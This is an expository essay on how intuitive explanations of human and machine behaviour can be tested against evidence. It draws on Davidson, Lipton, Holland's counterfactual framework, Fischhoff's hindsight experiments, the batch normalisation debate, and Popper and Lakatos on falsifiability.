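# Testing Intuitive Explanations of Human and Machine Behaviour Against Evidence

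## What an explanation of behaviour claims

An explanation of behaviour is an account of why a person or machine did a particular thing. Philosophers, psychologists, statisticians and AI researchers study such explanations, but most of those people give in daily life go unchecked. An intuitive explanation is one that people accept because it seems evident, not because anyone has tested it. Before testing one, an investigator has to know what it claims, and the word "because" leaves much of that unclear.

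In a scene adapted from a psychology experiment, Besch and Gerstenberg's *Why Someone Asked ‘Why’*, Sally and Frank are in a warm room, and Sally opens the window. One explanation is that she wanted cooler air. Another is that the radiator had been on all afternoon. A third is that receptors in her skin responded to the heat, signals travelled to her brain, and further signals moved her arm. All three sound right and can be true together.

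These explanations support different counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened had something been different. If Sally opened the window because she wanted cooler air, she would have left it shut had she believed the air outside was hotter. If the radiator made the difference, the window would have stayed shut with the radiator off. If the explanation about nerves is right, blocking the signals to her arm would have kept the window shut even though the room was hot and she wanted it cooler.

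Suppose someone objects that Sally was comfortable and opened the window for Frank's sake. This explanation competes with "she wanted cooler air", but both fit everything that anyone in the room saw. They differ only in what they imply Sally would have done if Frank had been out.

### Reasons, causes and mechanisms

A reason is what the agent was aiming at. Donald Davidson, in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), analysed it as two attitudes, favouring actions of a certain kind and believing that this action is of that kind. Sally favours whatever will cool the room and believes that opening the window will do it. A reason explains an act only under some description of it. In Davidson's example, someone flips a switch to light a room and unknowingly alerts a prowler. Flipping the switch and alerting the prowler are the same act, but the wish for light explains it only when it is described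 as flipping the switch.

Davidson's 1963 essay centres on a distinction that people overlook in ordinary talk. Someone can have a reason for an action and perform the action, but not for that reason. For example, a man who wants to lose weight and thinks exercise will help might exercise only because his friends do. Davidson argued that a person acts for a reason only if that reason caused the action.

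Many philosophers of the time disagreed. They held that a reason explains an action by redescribing it. Once we learn that the driver who raised an arm was signalling a turn, the movement makes sense. They also argued that causal claims rest on laws and induction, whereas people know their own reasons without either. Davidson conceded that explaining an action requires no laws, but still held that reasons are causes. He replied that showing the driver had a reason to raise an arm does not show that the arm went up for that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the causal view as dominant, though the dispute is not fully settled. The dispute affects how explanations can be tested. If a reason only has to make an action intelligible, a good enough story will always pass, but if it also has to be a cause, the explanation can be false however well the story fits.

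People easily confuse the reason someone acted with a reason that would justify the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of a government that taxes sugary drinks. The tax may reduce child obesity, which is a reason in its favour, but the government was motivated by some members' shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks. Proof that the tax works would not show why the government introduced it.

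A cause here means whatever made the difference, whether or not the agent had it in mind. Malle, Knobe and Nelson show in *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior* that everyday speech can use the same words to give a reason or another kind of cause. If Anne studied all night because she wanted to do well, she chose to study in light of that wish. The same wish could also make her nervous, but without any choice on her part, and she may not even have known that it was the cause. A reason explanation assumes that the agent was aware of the reason, so it makes no sense to say that Anne invited Ben to dinner because he had helped paint her room, but that she had no idea he had helped.

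People also explain deliberate acts by what lay behind the agent's reasons. Someone who says "Kim didn't vote because she is lazy" is citing laziness as background to Kim's decision, not claiming that she reflected on her laziness and concluded that she shouldn't vote. People often cite upbringing, culture and habit in the same way.

The distinction affects what studies find. Psychologists long sorted explanations by whether they cited the person or the situation, and textbooks taught that people explain their own acts by the situation and other people's by character. An analysis pooling 173 studies found that the average effect was close to zero. Malle and colleagues instead sorted explanations into reasons and background causes, and looked at which kinds of reason people gave. Across six studies, they found systematic differences between how people explained their own acts and how they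 explained other people's, which the person–situation division had missed.

A mechanism is how the behaviour came about, meaning the steps between cause and effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a minimal definition of a mechanism as parts whose activities and interactions are organised so that they are responsible for the phenomenon. Someone can know that the radiator made the difference to what Sally did without knowing anything about nerves. A physiologist who traced every nerve might still not know whether she did it for Frank.

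Successful prediction is not enough for an explanation of any of these kinds. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the standard example of a falling barometer, which lets someone predict a storm but does not help explain why it came. It also describes a disagreement relevant to Davidson's account. Some philosophers hold that explaining an act by its goals places it in a rational order as well as a causal one, so no explanation in terms of parts and causes could replace it. Many defenders of mechanism hope to explain goals causally too.

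### Why this rather than that

When someone asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he reportedly answered, "Because that's where the money is." The joke works because he explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, when the questioner wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than leading an honest life.

The same problem arises when we ask why Sally opened the window, a question with at least three right answers. The heat of the room may explain why she opened the window rather than leaving it shut. It does not explain why Sally rather than Frank got up (perhaps she was sitting nearer), or why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead.

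*Making a Difference*, by the philosopher Peter Lipton, argues that an explanation of why one thing happened rather than another should cite, roughly, a cause that was present in the first case and had no counterpart in the second. A drought may explain why India had a famine in one year rather than in other years. If neighbouring countries had the drought too, it cannot explain why the famine struck India rather than them, but a failure to store food might. Lipton also applies the rule to the philosopher David Lewis, who went to Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979. An invitation from Monash explains this only if Oxford did not invite him. Lewis's wish to be among good friends was one of the causes of his going to Monash, but it doesn't explain why he went there rather than to Oxford, because he had good friends in both places.

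So a true statement about a real cause can be the wrong answer, and checking an explanation means looking at something other than the case it explains. Someone who studied only the letter from Monash could not tell whether it made the difference. Lipton admits that his rule needs more work. Real cases usually differ in several ways at once, and sometimes there is no second case to look at, as when someone asks why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell.

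Speakers rarely state the contrast, so listeners have to guess it. Besch and Gerstenberg gave 200 people fifteen short stories like the one about Sally. One group said which contrast a questioner had in mind. Separate groups judged what could happen next in the story, which alternative was closest to what happened, or what could have happened instead. The contrasts people inferred correlated most strongly with judgements of what could have happened instead (0.82), followed by closeness (0.62) and what could happen next (0.58). These measures overlap heavily, and participants chose from three ready-made contrasts, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact figures. The ranking suggests that listeners fill in the contrast after learning how things turned out. An explanation may therefore sound right partly because the listener has supplied the question it answers.

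### One case, two outcomes

Lipton observed that comparing Smith, who fell ill, with Jones, who did not, is a substitute for something we would rather do, which is to compare Smith with Smith. Statisticians have a notation for that comparison. Let Y be the outcome of interest. For one person on one occasion, the effect of a factor is

Y(with) − Y(without),

where Y(with) is the outcome if the factor is present and Y(without) is the outcome for the same person, on the same occasion, if it is absent. Score an opened window as 1 and a shut one as 0. If Sally opens the window with the radiator on and would have left it shut with the radiator off, the radiator's effect is 1 − 0 = 1. If she would have opened it anyway, the effect is 1 − 1 = 0, and the radiator made no difference, however natural it is to mention it.

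Only one of the two outcomes ever happens. *Problem of causal inference* gives the example of Joyce, a patient who would live another four years on the standard treatment and one year after a new operation. The operation's effect on Joyce is 1 − 4 = −3 years. But if she gets the standard treatment, her doctors see her live four years and never learn how long she would have lived after the operation. Nobody can observe both outcomes on the same unit, so nobody can observe the effect. The statistician Paul Holland named this the fundamental problem of causal inference in *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986).

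Holland stresses the word "observe", because people do learn about effects with the help of assumptions. When I flick a light switch and the room lights up, I assume that it would have stayed dark otherwise, though I feel that I have seen both outcomes. If the light had been flickering by itself all evening, I would quickly lose confidence in that assumption. Holland calls relying on such assumptions the scientific solution. It requires either that the response stay the same over time and the first trial not affect the second, or that two different units be alike in every way that matters. These conditions mostly hold for lamps and mostly fail for people. A fourth-grader who has spent a year on a new arithmetic course cannot go back and spend that year on the old one. If someone cools the room and asks Sally to sit through the afternoon again, she has already sat through it in the heat and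 is no longer unsuspecting.

The statistical solution, as Holland calls it, estimates the average effect over many people instead of the effect on each one. An experimenter randomly assigns people to have the factor or not, and subtracts one group's average outcome from the other's. Random assignment makes it reasonable to treat the groups as alike in everything else, so the difference estimates the average effect. That average may be a poor guide to the effect on any particular person. If the arithmetic course raised half the pupils' scores by ten points and lowered the other half's by ten, the average effect would be zero, even though the course changed every pupil's score.

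Holland's framework also limits what can count as a cause. It must have been possible for each unit to be exposed to the cause or not, so a pupil's schooling can be a cause of a test score but the pupil's race or gender, in Holland's sense, cannot. Not everyone accepts so strict a rule, but it raises a problem for "Kim didn't vote because she is lazy". Y(without) requires a Kim who isn't lazy but is otherwise the same, and it is hard to say who that would be.

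### Explaining a learned system

A learned system is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from handwritten rules. The best-known examples are the language models behind chatbots. Each is a neural network, a very large arrangement of simple arithmetic operations controlled by billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first train the network on enormous amounts of text. At each point in the text, the network assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens (words or fragments of words), and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights slightly so that the token that came next gets a higher probability. Further training rewards responses that people or automatic graders score highly. Nobody writes the rule that produces a given answer, so even the developers have to investigate why their models behave as they do.

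The prompt is the text that the model receives, including the user's request, any standing instructions and the conversation so far. In sampling, the model computes probabilities for the next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can lead to different responses, so an investigator usually collects several and reports how often a behaviour occurs. Many models write a chain of thought, a step-by-step text that comes before the answer. It reads like a statement of reasons, but it may not match what produced the answer. Activations are the numbers that the network computes internally while it processes an input. They change with every prompt, while the weights are fixed after training.

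People explain a model's behaviour with the same kinds of "because" they use for a person's. They say that a model gave a wrong answer because it wanted to please the user, because of a phrase in the prompt, because certain activations were high, or because of its training, much as they might explain Kim's behaviour by her upbringing. The right explanation also depends on what the asker is contrasting the behaviour with. Besch and Gerstenberg gave their stories to four language models, the newest being GPT-5.2 from 2025, and compared each model's most frequent reading of the "why" question with people's. Llama-3.1-70B agreed with people on 12 of the 15 stories, GPT-5.2 on 10, and two much smaller models on 6 and 5. Someone who asks a chatbot "why did you do that?" would therefore do well to name the alternative they have in mind.

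Investigators can test models in ways they cannot test people. They can run a model again from exactly the same starting point, edit its input and, with access to the weights, read its activations or alter them midway. Holland's conditions for the scientific solution, which are doubtful for people, hold almost by construction for a model with fixed weights and no stored memory, because it carries nothing over from one run to the next. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 26 of 30 responses, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers that a short piece of code would return. When the inputs named "max" and "min" were renamed "a" and "b", it did so in only 1 of 30. Expressed as a difference between these two rates, Y(with) minus Y(without) is 83 percentage points.

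None of this proves that an explanation is true. The rerun shows only what one edit did to one prompt. "The model goes by the names instead of working through the arithmetic" also covers other names and other programs, and it could be wrong about those. Karvonen and colleagues often found the written explanations from their own investigations compelling, but judged that many were likely to be partly wrong or to miss something important. They used only the measured outcomes as the standard of truth. They also confine their explanations to behaviour. If changing the names removes an error, that doesn't show what happened in the activations or what in the training data gave the names so much influence.

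Three questions remain. Can evidence refute an explanation that seems evident, or will its defenders always find a way to keep it? That depends on whether the explanation is falsifiable, meaning that it rules out some possible observation. How does refutation work for learned systems, which are easy to rerun but which people describe with words, such as "wanted" and "knew", that come from explaining one another? And what can we learn from a single case, given that showing what caused one event is different from finding a rule that holds for the next?

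## Why an explanation can seem obvious and be wrong

Anyone who hears that Sally opened the window because she was hot will probably accept it at once. The explanation fits what they know, and they feel no need to ask more. Philosophers call this feeling a sense of understanding, and *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that people often have it when they don't understand. The feeling is a fact about the listener, not evidence for the explanation. Evidence is something we would be less likely to find if the explanation were false, such as a record of Sally leaving the window shut on cool days.

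The feeling that an explanation is right is evidence for it only if true explanations produce that feeling more often than false ones do. An experienced doctor's hunch sometimes meets this condition.

### Findings that anyone could have predicted

During the Second World War, researchers working for the US Army surveyed soldiers about their morale, health and ambitions, publishing the results in 1949 as *The American Soldier*. A writer in Partisan Review (1949) conceded that the problems were important but attacked social science's "pretensions to new knowledge". The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld addressed the charge of obviousness in a review of the first two volumes, *The American Soldier* (1949), by listing some of the findings. Grogan-Kaylor, in *Everything Is Obvious Once You Know The Answer*, quotes three of them: better educated men showed more neurotic symptoms than less educated men,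 men from the country were usually in better spirits than men from cities, and Southerners coped better than Northerners with the heat of the South Sea Islands.

People can easily find reasons for a false claim. In his review of *The American Soldier*, a study of US troops in the Second World War, Paul Lazarsfeld presented several statements as findings, including that rural men were in better spirits than city men and that Southerners coped better than Northerners with hot climates. Readers could easily explain both, since farm boys were used to hard work and Southerners to hot weather. Lazarsfeld asked why anyone should spend money establishing such things, then revealed that every statement on the list was the opposite of what the researchers had found.

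The true findings are just as easy to explain. City men coped better with army life, and Yang, in *Is Common Sense Truly Sensible?*, passes on a reason from the sociologist Duncan Watts: they were already used to crowds, chains of command and dress codes. If a reader would have found either version obvious, the feeling can't help them tell which is true. Probability theory makes this exact. For someone who hears a statement and finds it obvious,

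odds that it is true = earlier odds × P(obvious if true) / P(obvious if false).

Suppose 80% of true statements of this kind seem obvious, and so do 80% of false ones. The fact that a statement seems obvious then doesn't change the odds that it is true. If only 20% of the false ones seemed obvious, it would multiply those odds by four.

Lazarsfeld did not measure either percentage. He chose the items himself, presumably because they would surprise people, and one of them, that Southerners coped no better than Northerners with the heat, was a finding of no difference rather than a true reversal. Readers raised both objections in the comments on *hindsight devalues science*, a popular retelling on the forum LessWrong.

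Research on teaching has also been called obvious, and psychologists have tested whether it is. Townsend (1995), in *Effects of Accuracy and Plausibility in Predicting Results of Research Findings*, gave 220 students of educational psychology, some of them experienced teachers, 16 findings about classrooms, half of them false. The participants were as likely to predict the false findings as the real ones. Wong (1995), in *Research on Teaching*, had 1,215 volunteers in Singapore and the San Francisco Bay Area judge 12 findings or their opposites. The volunteers "could not always" tell the real findings from the opposites, so presumably they sometimes could.

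Townsend and Wong also attached explanations to some of the statements. The explanations tended to make people agree with a finding in Townsend's study, and to make the finding seem more obvious in Wong's. An explanation that does this as much for false statements as for true ones makes people more confident without helping them tell which statements are true.

### Knowing how things turned out

People nearly always explain behaviour after it has happened. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured the effect of this timing in three experiments, published in 1975 as *Hindsight ≠ foresight*.

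In the first experiment, students in Israel read a short description of an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some read only the description. Others also read a sentence saying that one of four possible outcomes had happened. Only one outcome could be true, so most of these readers were given a false one. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the description.

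In one group of students, those who were not told the outcome gave a British victory over the Gurkhas a 33.8% chance, while those told that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Students who were falsely told that the Gurkhas had won gave that outcome a 38.4% chance, compared with 21.3% among those not told the outcome. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events. In every one, people who were told an outcome rated it as more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

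Readers also disagreed about which facts mattered, depending on who they believed had won. One fact was that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale of relevance, readers who believed that the British had won rated this fact 5.78 on average, and readers who believed that the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11. Both groups had the same twelve facts but put together different explanations from them.

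Fischhoff saw that this might not be a mistake. Learning who won a war can reasonably teach us something about such wars, and nobody knows the correct probability of an event that happened once. In the second experiment, he therefore asked 80 students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, which made the answers of uninformed readers the correct ones. The students' estimates were still too high by 9.2 points on average, nearly the whole of the original effect. Either they did not notice that knowing the outcome had changed their judgement, or they could not undo the change.

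Attempts to replicate the finding have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of repeated studies, lists one success and two failures, the latter from 2024 and 2025. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a difference of 0.60 standard deviations, which psychologists would call medium-sized. Fischhoff's percentages are therefore a poor guide to how large the bias will be in a new group. However, a study with a different design also found the bias. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth had people estimate the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Weeks or months later, for events they believed had happened, the same people remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had.

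Fischhoff thought the worst effect of hindsight is that it impedes learning. People use past events to check their rules about how the world works. If every outcome looks like one they would have expected, their rules always seem correct and they see no reason to change them.

### Other people's minds

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James warned psychologists against confusing their own standpoint with that of the mental state they are describing, a mistake he called the psychologist's fallacy. For example, a psychologist who knows that a baby is crying from hunger might report that the baby thinks it is hungry, when the baby may only feel bad.

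Later writers stretched James's term to cover the broader habit of assuming that other people think as we do. This habit matters more in everyday explanation, and Fischhoff's third experiment shows when it works and when it fails. He asked 94 students to guess how students elsewhere, who did not know the outcome, had judged the same events. Some of the 94 did not know the outcome either, and their guesses differed by an average of 3.5 percentage points from the estimates uninformed readers had given in the first experiment. The others had read an outcome, and they overestimated how likely the uninformed students had thought it was by an average of 8.7 points. Fischhoff concluded that people guess at others' judgements by working out what their own would be.

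The method worked well when the guesser knew as little as the person being guessed about, and badly when the guesser knew more. People explaining someone else's behaviour often know more than that person did. For example, an observer who can see Frank sweating will easily assume that Sally saw it too and opened the window for his sake.

### Explaining how something works

Hindsight affects judgements about why things happened. People also overrate how well they understand the way things work, but they can discover this mistake by attempting an explanation.

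In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed that people overestimate how well they understand the way things work. *Understanding, fast and shallow* reports that participants first learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zips and can openers. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step causal account, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. They rated themselves again along the way, and their ratings fell once they had tried to explain. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. General overconfidence can't fully explain it, because people overrated themselves more on mechanisms than on national capitals, film plots or recipes.

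People may mistake knowing how to use something for understanding its mechanism. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks how a wireless speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it, not how short-range radio works. Similarly, an observer who knows Sally's reason for opening the window could feel that nothing about the act is left to explain.

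However, Meyers and colleagues (2023) found in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* that explaining one thing also exposes the illusion about unrelated things. If so, part of the fall in ratings is a general loss of confidence, and people can't use that part to identify which of their explanations are shallow. The classic items are also devices and natural phenomena rather than people's actions, so applying the result to explanations of behaviour requires a further inference. *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (Keil, 2010) describes laypeople's explanations of the world as coarse and full of gaps, and suggests that scientists may not be so different.

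*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) describes how someone asked Isaac Newton in the 1690s which of three outcomes with dice was the most probable. Newton calculated the right answer, but his verbal explanation was wrong, because the same reasoning would have produced wrong answers for slightly different versions of the problem. A correct result can thus hide a bad explanation, and Shiffrin and colleagues warn that a satisfying explanation may discourage scientists from looking further. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, is more hopeful. Heck argues that scientists who treat every explanation as provisional need not be under an illusion, and that they can expose weak explanations by writing down their predictions before collecting data and by stating their theories as formal models.

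### The case of batch normalisation

Machine-learning researchers had a Newton-like experience with one of their own methods, which worked very well and came with an explanation that seemed evident.

A neural network computes in layers, each taking the activations of the layer before it as input, and it trains on small batches of examples. In 2015 Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced batch normalisation, which rescales activations within each batch. If y is an activation, μ its mean over the batch and σ its standard deviation, the method replaces y with

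γ(y − μ)/σ + β,

where γ and β are two further numbers that the network learns. Networks with this step train faster and more reliably, and it soon became standard.

Whenever training adjusts the early layers, the inputs to the later layers change, so the later layers have to keep adapting. Ioffe and Szegedy called this change in inputs internal covariate shift, and said that batch normalisation helps by reducing it. The idea is easy to grasp, and it fits the formula, which sets the mean and spread of each activation.

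In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt criticised papers in their field for often failing to separate explanation from speculation. One of their examples was Ioffe and Szegedy's account, which later authors repeated as a known fact even though Ioffe and Szegedy had not said how to measure the change in distribution.

In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested this account. If batch normalisation works by keeping each layer's inputs stable, making those inputs unstable again should remove the benefit. The researchers trained three versions of an image-recognition network: a plain one, one with batch normalisation, and one with batch normalisation followed by random noise. The noise shifted and stretched the activations differently at every training step, which made the inputs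 less stable than in the plain network.

The noisy version trained almost as well as the one with ordinary batch normalisation, and both did much better than the plain network. This shows that a network can benefit from batch normalisation without having stable inputs, and it is strong evidence against the idea that stable inputs were responsible for the benefit. Instability can still be harmful, though, because the same amount of noise stopped the plain network from training at all.

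The mean and spread of a layer's inputs may be the wrong things to measure, so Santurkar and colleagues also tried a definition of shift closer to the original worry. A layer's gradient indicates how its weights should change to reduce the network's error. They measured shift as ‖G − G′‖, the size of the difference between the layer's gradient before the earlier layers update (G) and after (G′). By this measure, networks with batch normalisation often had more shift than networks without it. In a simplified 25-layer network, the version without batch normalisation had almost no shift, yet the version with it trained far better.

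"How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?" proposes a different explanation for why batch normalisation speeds up training. If the network's error is the height of a landscape, training is a walk downhill. The paper argues that batch normalisation makes this landscape smoother, so the downhill direction stays reliable over a longer step and training can go faster. It reports measurements of the smoothing and a proof that it occurs under certain conditions. It also reports that other ways of normalising activations smoothed the landscape and sped up training about as much, even though they did not stabilise each layer's inputs.

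The evidence that batch normalisation helps by smoothing the loss landscape is less direct than the evidence against the old account, that it helps by removing internal covariate shift. Researchers tested the old account by putting the shift back. For smoothing, they showed mainly that it accompanies better training, and gave a good argument for why it should help. Later writers have treated smoothing as one part of the answer. *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) sets it beside another proposal, that batch normalisation may help networks with shortcuts that let signals skip layers by favouring the shorter routes early in training. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021), a survey, says that batch normalisation can make the landscape considerably smoother "in certain situations", and mentions internal covariate shift only as the problem its inventors set out to solve.

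The success of batch normalisation probably made the original explanation of why it works look better supported than it was. But every rival explanation also implied that the method would work, so its success was not evidence for one over another.

### When a feeling of obviousness deserves weight

A fairer test of intuition is to ask for predictions before anyone knows the result. Katherine Milkman and colleagues did this in an experiment with 61,293 members of an American gym chain, reported in *Megastudies Improve the Impact of Applied Behavioural Science* (2021). Thirty scientists, working in small teams, designed 54 four-week programmes to get people to exercise more. About 45% of the programmes significantly increased weekly visits, by between 9% and 27%. The most successful offered a small reward for coming back after a missed workout. The rest produced no clear increase, though presumably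 each had seemed promising to the people who designed it. Outside judges, including professors of public health and practitioners of behavioural science, failed to predict which programmes would work best.

Laypeople have done better at a different task. Suzanne Hoogeveen and colleagues described 27 well-known findings to 233 people without a doctorate in psychology and asked them to predict whether other researchers had been able to repeat each one (*Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, 2020). The participants were right 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and 67% of the time when they also learned how strong the original evidence was. If they were equally accurate for findings that replicated and findings that didn't, a prediction of success multiplies the odds that a finding replicated by 0.59/0.41, or about 1.4, and by about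 2 with the extra information, which makes it useful but far from conclusive evidence.

A difference between the two tasks may explain the results. Hoogeveen's participants judged whether an effect was real, whereas Milkman's judges had to say which of many plausible programmes would have the largest effect. In Scientific American's *The Anti-Predictor*, Watts says that people are reasonably good at spotting factors that might matter but bad at weighing them against each other. Lazarsfeld's example fits this. Being used to hardship probably helped country recruits, and being used to crowds and orders probably helped city recruits. Both explanations are common sense, but it took a survey to find out which group did better.

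Intuition also deserves some credit for answering questions that researchers rarely study. A LessWrong commenter gave the example of whether extreme lack of sleep is bad for people. Everyone knows it is, so a study confirming it would attract little interest. If researchers tend to study what is in doubt, and teachers demonstrate the most surprising results, published findings that contradict common sense will make it seem less reliable than it is in daily life.

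Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, concluded in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that intuition is trustworthy where events follow stable patterns and people have had enough practice and feedback to learn them. Frank may meet that standard if he has shared a room with Sally for years, often guessed what she would do, and often found out that he was wrong. A visitor who has just met her has had no such practice or feedback, however obvious their explanation seems.

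Even Frank should make his prediction before Sally gets up. Fischhoff's second experiment suggests that if he asked himself afterwards whether he would have been surprised had she stayed in her chair, his answer would be unreliable.

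## Falsifiability and the strength of a test

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. Predicting what Sally will do won't help Frank if nothing she does could prove the prediction wrong. "Sally will open the window if she feels like it" fits both an open window and a shut one, whereas "Sally will open the window today if the room gets above 25 degrees" would be wrong if the room reached 27 degrees in the afternoon and she left the window shut.

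A falsifiable claim can be true, though people easily confuse being falsifiable with being false. The prediction about 25 degrees may well come true, but it is falsifiable only because it rules out some outcomes. A claim can also be falsifiable before anyone has tested it, as this one is in the morning, before the room has warmed up.

An unfalsifiable claim can still be meaningful, since everyone understands "if she feels like it". The philosopher Karl Popper, in *Science* (1962), made this point against Ludwig Wittgenstein, who had treated statements as meaningless if observation could not settle them. Popper wanted only to separate the claims of science from other claims, and he thought that an untestable myth could contain an important idea. Astrologers, for example, believed that heavenly bodies influence events on Earth. Galileo rejected the theory that the Moon causes the tides, in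 Popper's view because it resembled astrology, but the theory was right.

Falsifiability also comes in degrees. If Frank predicts that Sally will open the window within ten minutes of the room reaching 25 degrees, he rules out more than before and takes a greater risk of being wrong. Popper thought that the more a theory rules out, the better it is.

### The drowning child

In 1919, Popper did social work in Vienna with Alfred Adler, a psychologist who traced behaviour to feelings of inferiority. Popper once told him about a child who did not seem to fit the theory. Adler had never seen the child but easily explained the case, and said he was sure "because of my thousandfold experience". Popper replied that the new case presumably made it thousand-and-one-fold. He suspected that Adler had also read the theory into the earlier cases and then counted each one as support.

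Popper illustrated the problem with two men. One pushes a child into the water to drown it, and the other dies trying to save the child. A follower of Sigmund Freud could say that the first man suffered from repression (keeping an unacceptable wish out of consciousness) and that the second had achieved sublimation (turning such a wish to a worthy purpose). A follower of Adler could say that both men felt inferior, and that one needed to prove he dared to commit a crime and the other that he dared to attempt a rescue. Popper's argument runs as follows:

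1. Freud's and Adler's followers could explain any human behaviour, including two opposite acts, with equal ease.
2. If a theory fits every possible behaviour, no behaviour could contradict it.
3. An observation supports a theory only if it comes from a test that the theory could have failed.
4. So the cases that Freud's and Adler's followers collected did not support their theories, which were not scientific as they stood.

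The first premise is the weakest. Popper supported it with this example and the remark that he could not think of any behaviour that either theory would fail to fit. The example also works better against Adler than against Freud. In Popper's account, Adler's followers would attribute the same feeling of inferiority to both men, so even someone who knew about the feeling beforehand could not have predicted which man would do what. Freud's followers would attribute repression to one man and sublimation to the other. If an analyst could tell the two conditions apart before either man acted, Freud's theory might rule something out.

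The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum attacked the first premise in a talk described by the University of Pittsburgh (2006). He complained that Popper had called psychoanalysis unfalsifiable merely because he could not think of a way to falsify it. Grünbaum also asked why analysts would need to protect their theory with excuses, as Popper said they did, if nothing could refute it. Popper avoids this second objection at least in *Science*, where he accuses Marxists of explaining away failed predictions but says Freud and Adler made no testable predictions at all.

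Grünbaum's favourite counterexample, which he also discusses in a letter to The New York Review of Books, was Freud's claim that repressed homosexuality develops into paranoia. If paranoia always has this cause, it should become rarer where people stop condemning homosexuality and so have less reason to repress it. Finding no such decline would count against Freud. Louis Sass (1998) accepts that this claim may yield refutable predictions but says that many of Freud's other claims clearly don't.

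Both sides have a point, because Freud's theory is a large collection of claims, some easier to test than others. Popper's later statement, quoted in Grünbaum's *The Degeneration of Popper's Theory of Demarcation*, that the theory "simply does not have potential falsifiers" is too sweeping. But the explanation of the two men is still worthless as evidence unless someone can identify repression without waiting to see what the man does. Grünbaum thought that Freud's theory was falsifiable but badly supported. In an interview with Simply Charly, he argued that analysts' suggestions hopelessly contaminate what patients say in treatment, and that evidence from elsewhere is sparse.

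### Blaming an assumption

The prediction about paranoia also depends on the assumption that people repress homosexuality less when society condemns it less. If paranoia did not decline, a Freudian could give up that assumption and keep the theory. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem. An explanation usually yields a prediction only when combined with other assumptions, so a failed prediction shows that the explanation or at least one of the assumptions is false, but not which.

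The psychologist Paul Meehl, in *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable* (1990), gives an example. An investigator has a theory about how introverts and extraverts differ in their need for company under stress. To make students anxious, the investigator falsely tells some of them that they got an F in an exam. The students then make up stories about pictures, which the investigator scores for signs of wanting company. Let T be the theory, A₁ the assumption that news of an F makes students anxious, A₂ the assumption that the stories reveal a need for company, and C the assumption that nothing else interferes. If O is the predicted result, the logic of a failure is

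(T and A₁ and A₂ and C) implies O
O did not happen
so T is false, or A₁ is, or A₂ is, or C is.

Meehl shows that a failed prediction could easily be due to something other than T. A top student might not believe the grade, or might be furious about it, and anger could change the stories. A weak student might be used to Fs and hardly mind. Meehl considers the two auxiliary assumptions arguably as doubtful as T. Even if A₁, A₂ and C each independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all three were true would be only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%.

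An investigator can reduce the problem by checking the assumptions separately, for example by measuring whether the students became anxious. Santurkar and colleagues similarly tested the old explanation of batch normalisation with a second measure of instability. But nobody can check every assumption, and the assumption that nothing else interferes has endless possible exceptions.

### When a rescue is legitimate

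The philosopher Imre Lakatos argued that even the best physics, like psychoanalysis, can be protected from contrary evidence. In *The Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, he imagines a physicist who uses Newton's theory to calculate the path of a newly discovered planet. When the planet strays from that path, the physicist suggests that an unknown planet is pulling on it. A new telescope reveals no such planet, so the physicist suggests that a cloud of dust is hiding it. When a satellite detects no cloud, the physicist suggests that a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments, and never concludes that Newton was wrong.

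Popper asked what observation would persuade an analyst to give up psychoanalysis itself and not just one diagnosis. Lakatos replied that a Newtonian would find the equivalent question just as hard. He considered Newtonians scientific, so he looked for a rule that would permit some ways of rescuing a theory from contrary evidence and not others.

His rule applies to a series of theories instead of a single one. The theories share the same central claims, but each revises the auxiliary assumptions. A revision is progressive if it predicts something people would not otherwise have expected, and if some of its new predictions turn out to be true. It is degenerating if it only accommodates what people already know, or if its new predictions keep failing. The imaginary physicist was right to propose an unseen planet, because astronomers could look for one. But since nobody found the planet, the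 cloud or the magnetic field, the series of revisions was degenerating.

Two cases show why Lakatos did not want scientists to abandon a theory at its first failure. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains, if the Earth goes round the Sun, the nearest stars should seem to shift slightly during the year. Astronomers kept Copernicus's theory, published in 1543, even though nobody could detect this shift until better instruments revealed it in 1838. Astronomers also kept Newton's theory when Mercury's orbit differed from its predictions, but in that case the theory was wrong, and Einstein's replaced it.

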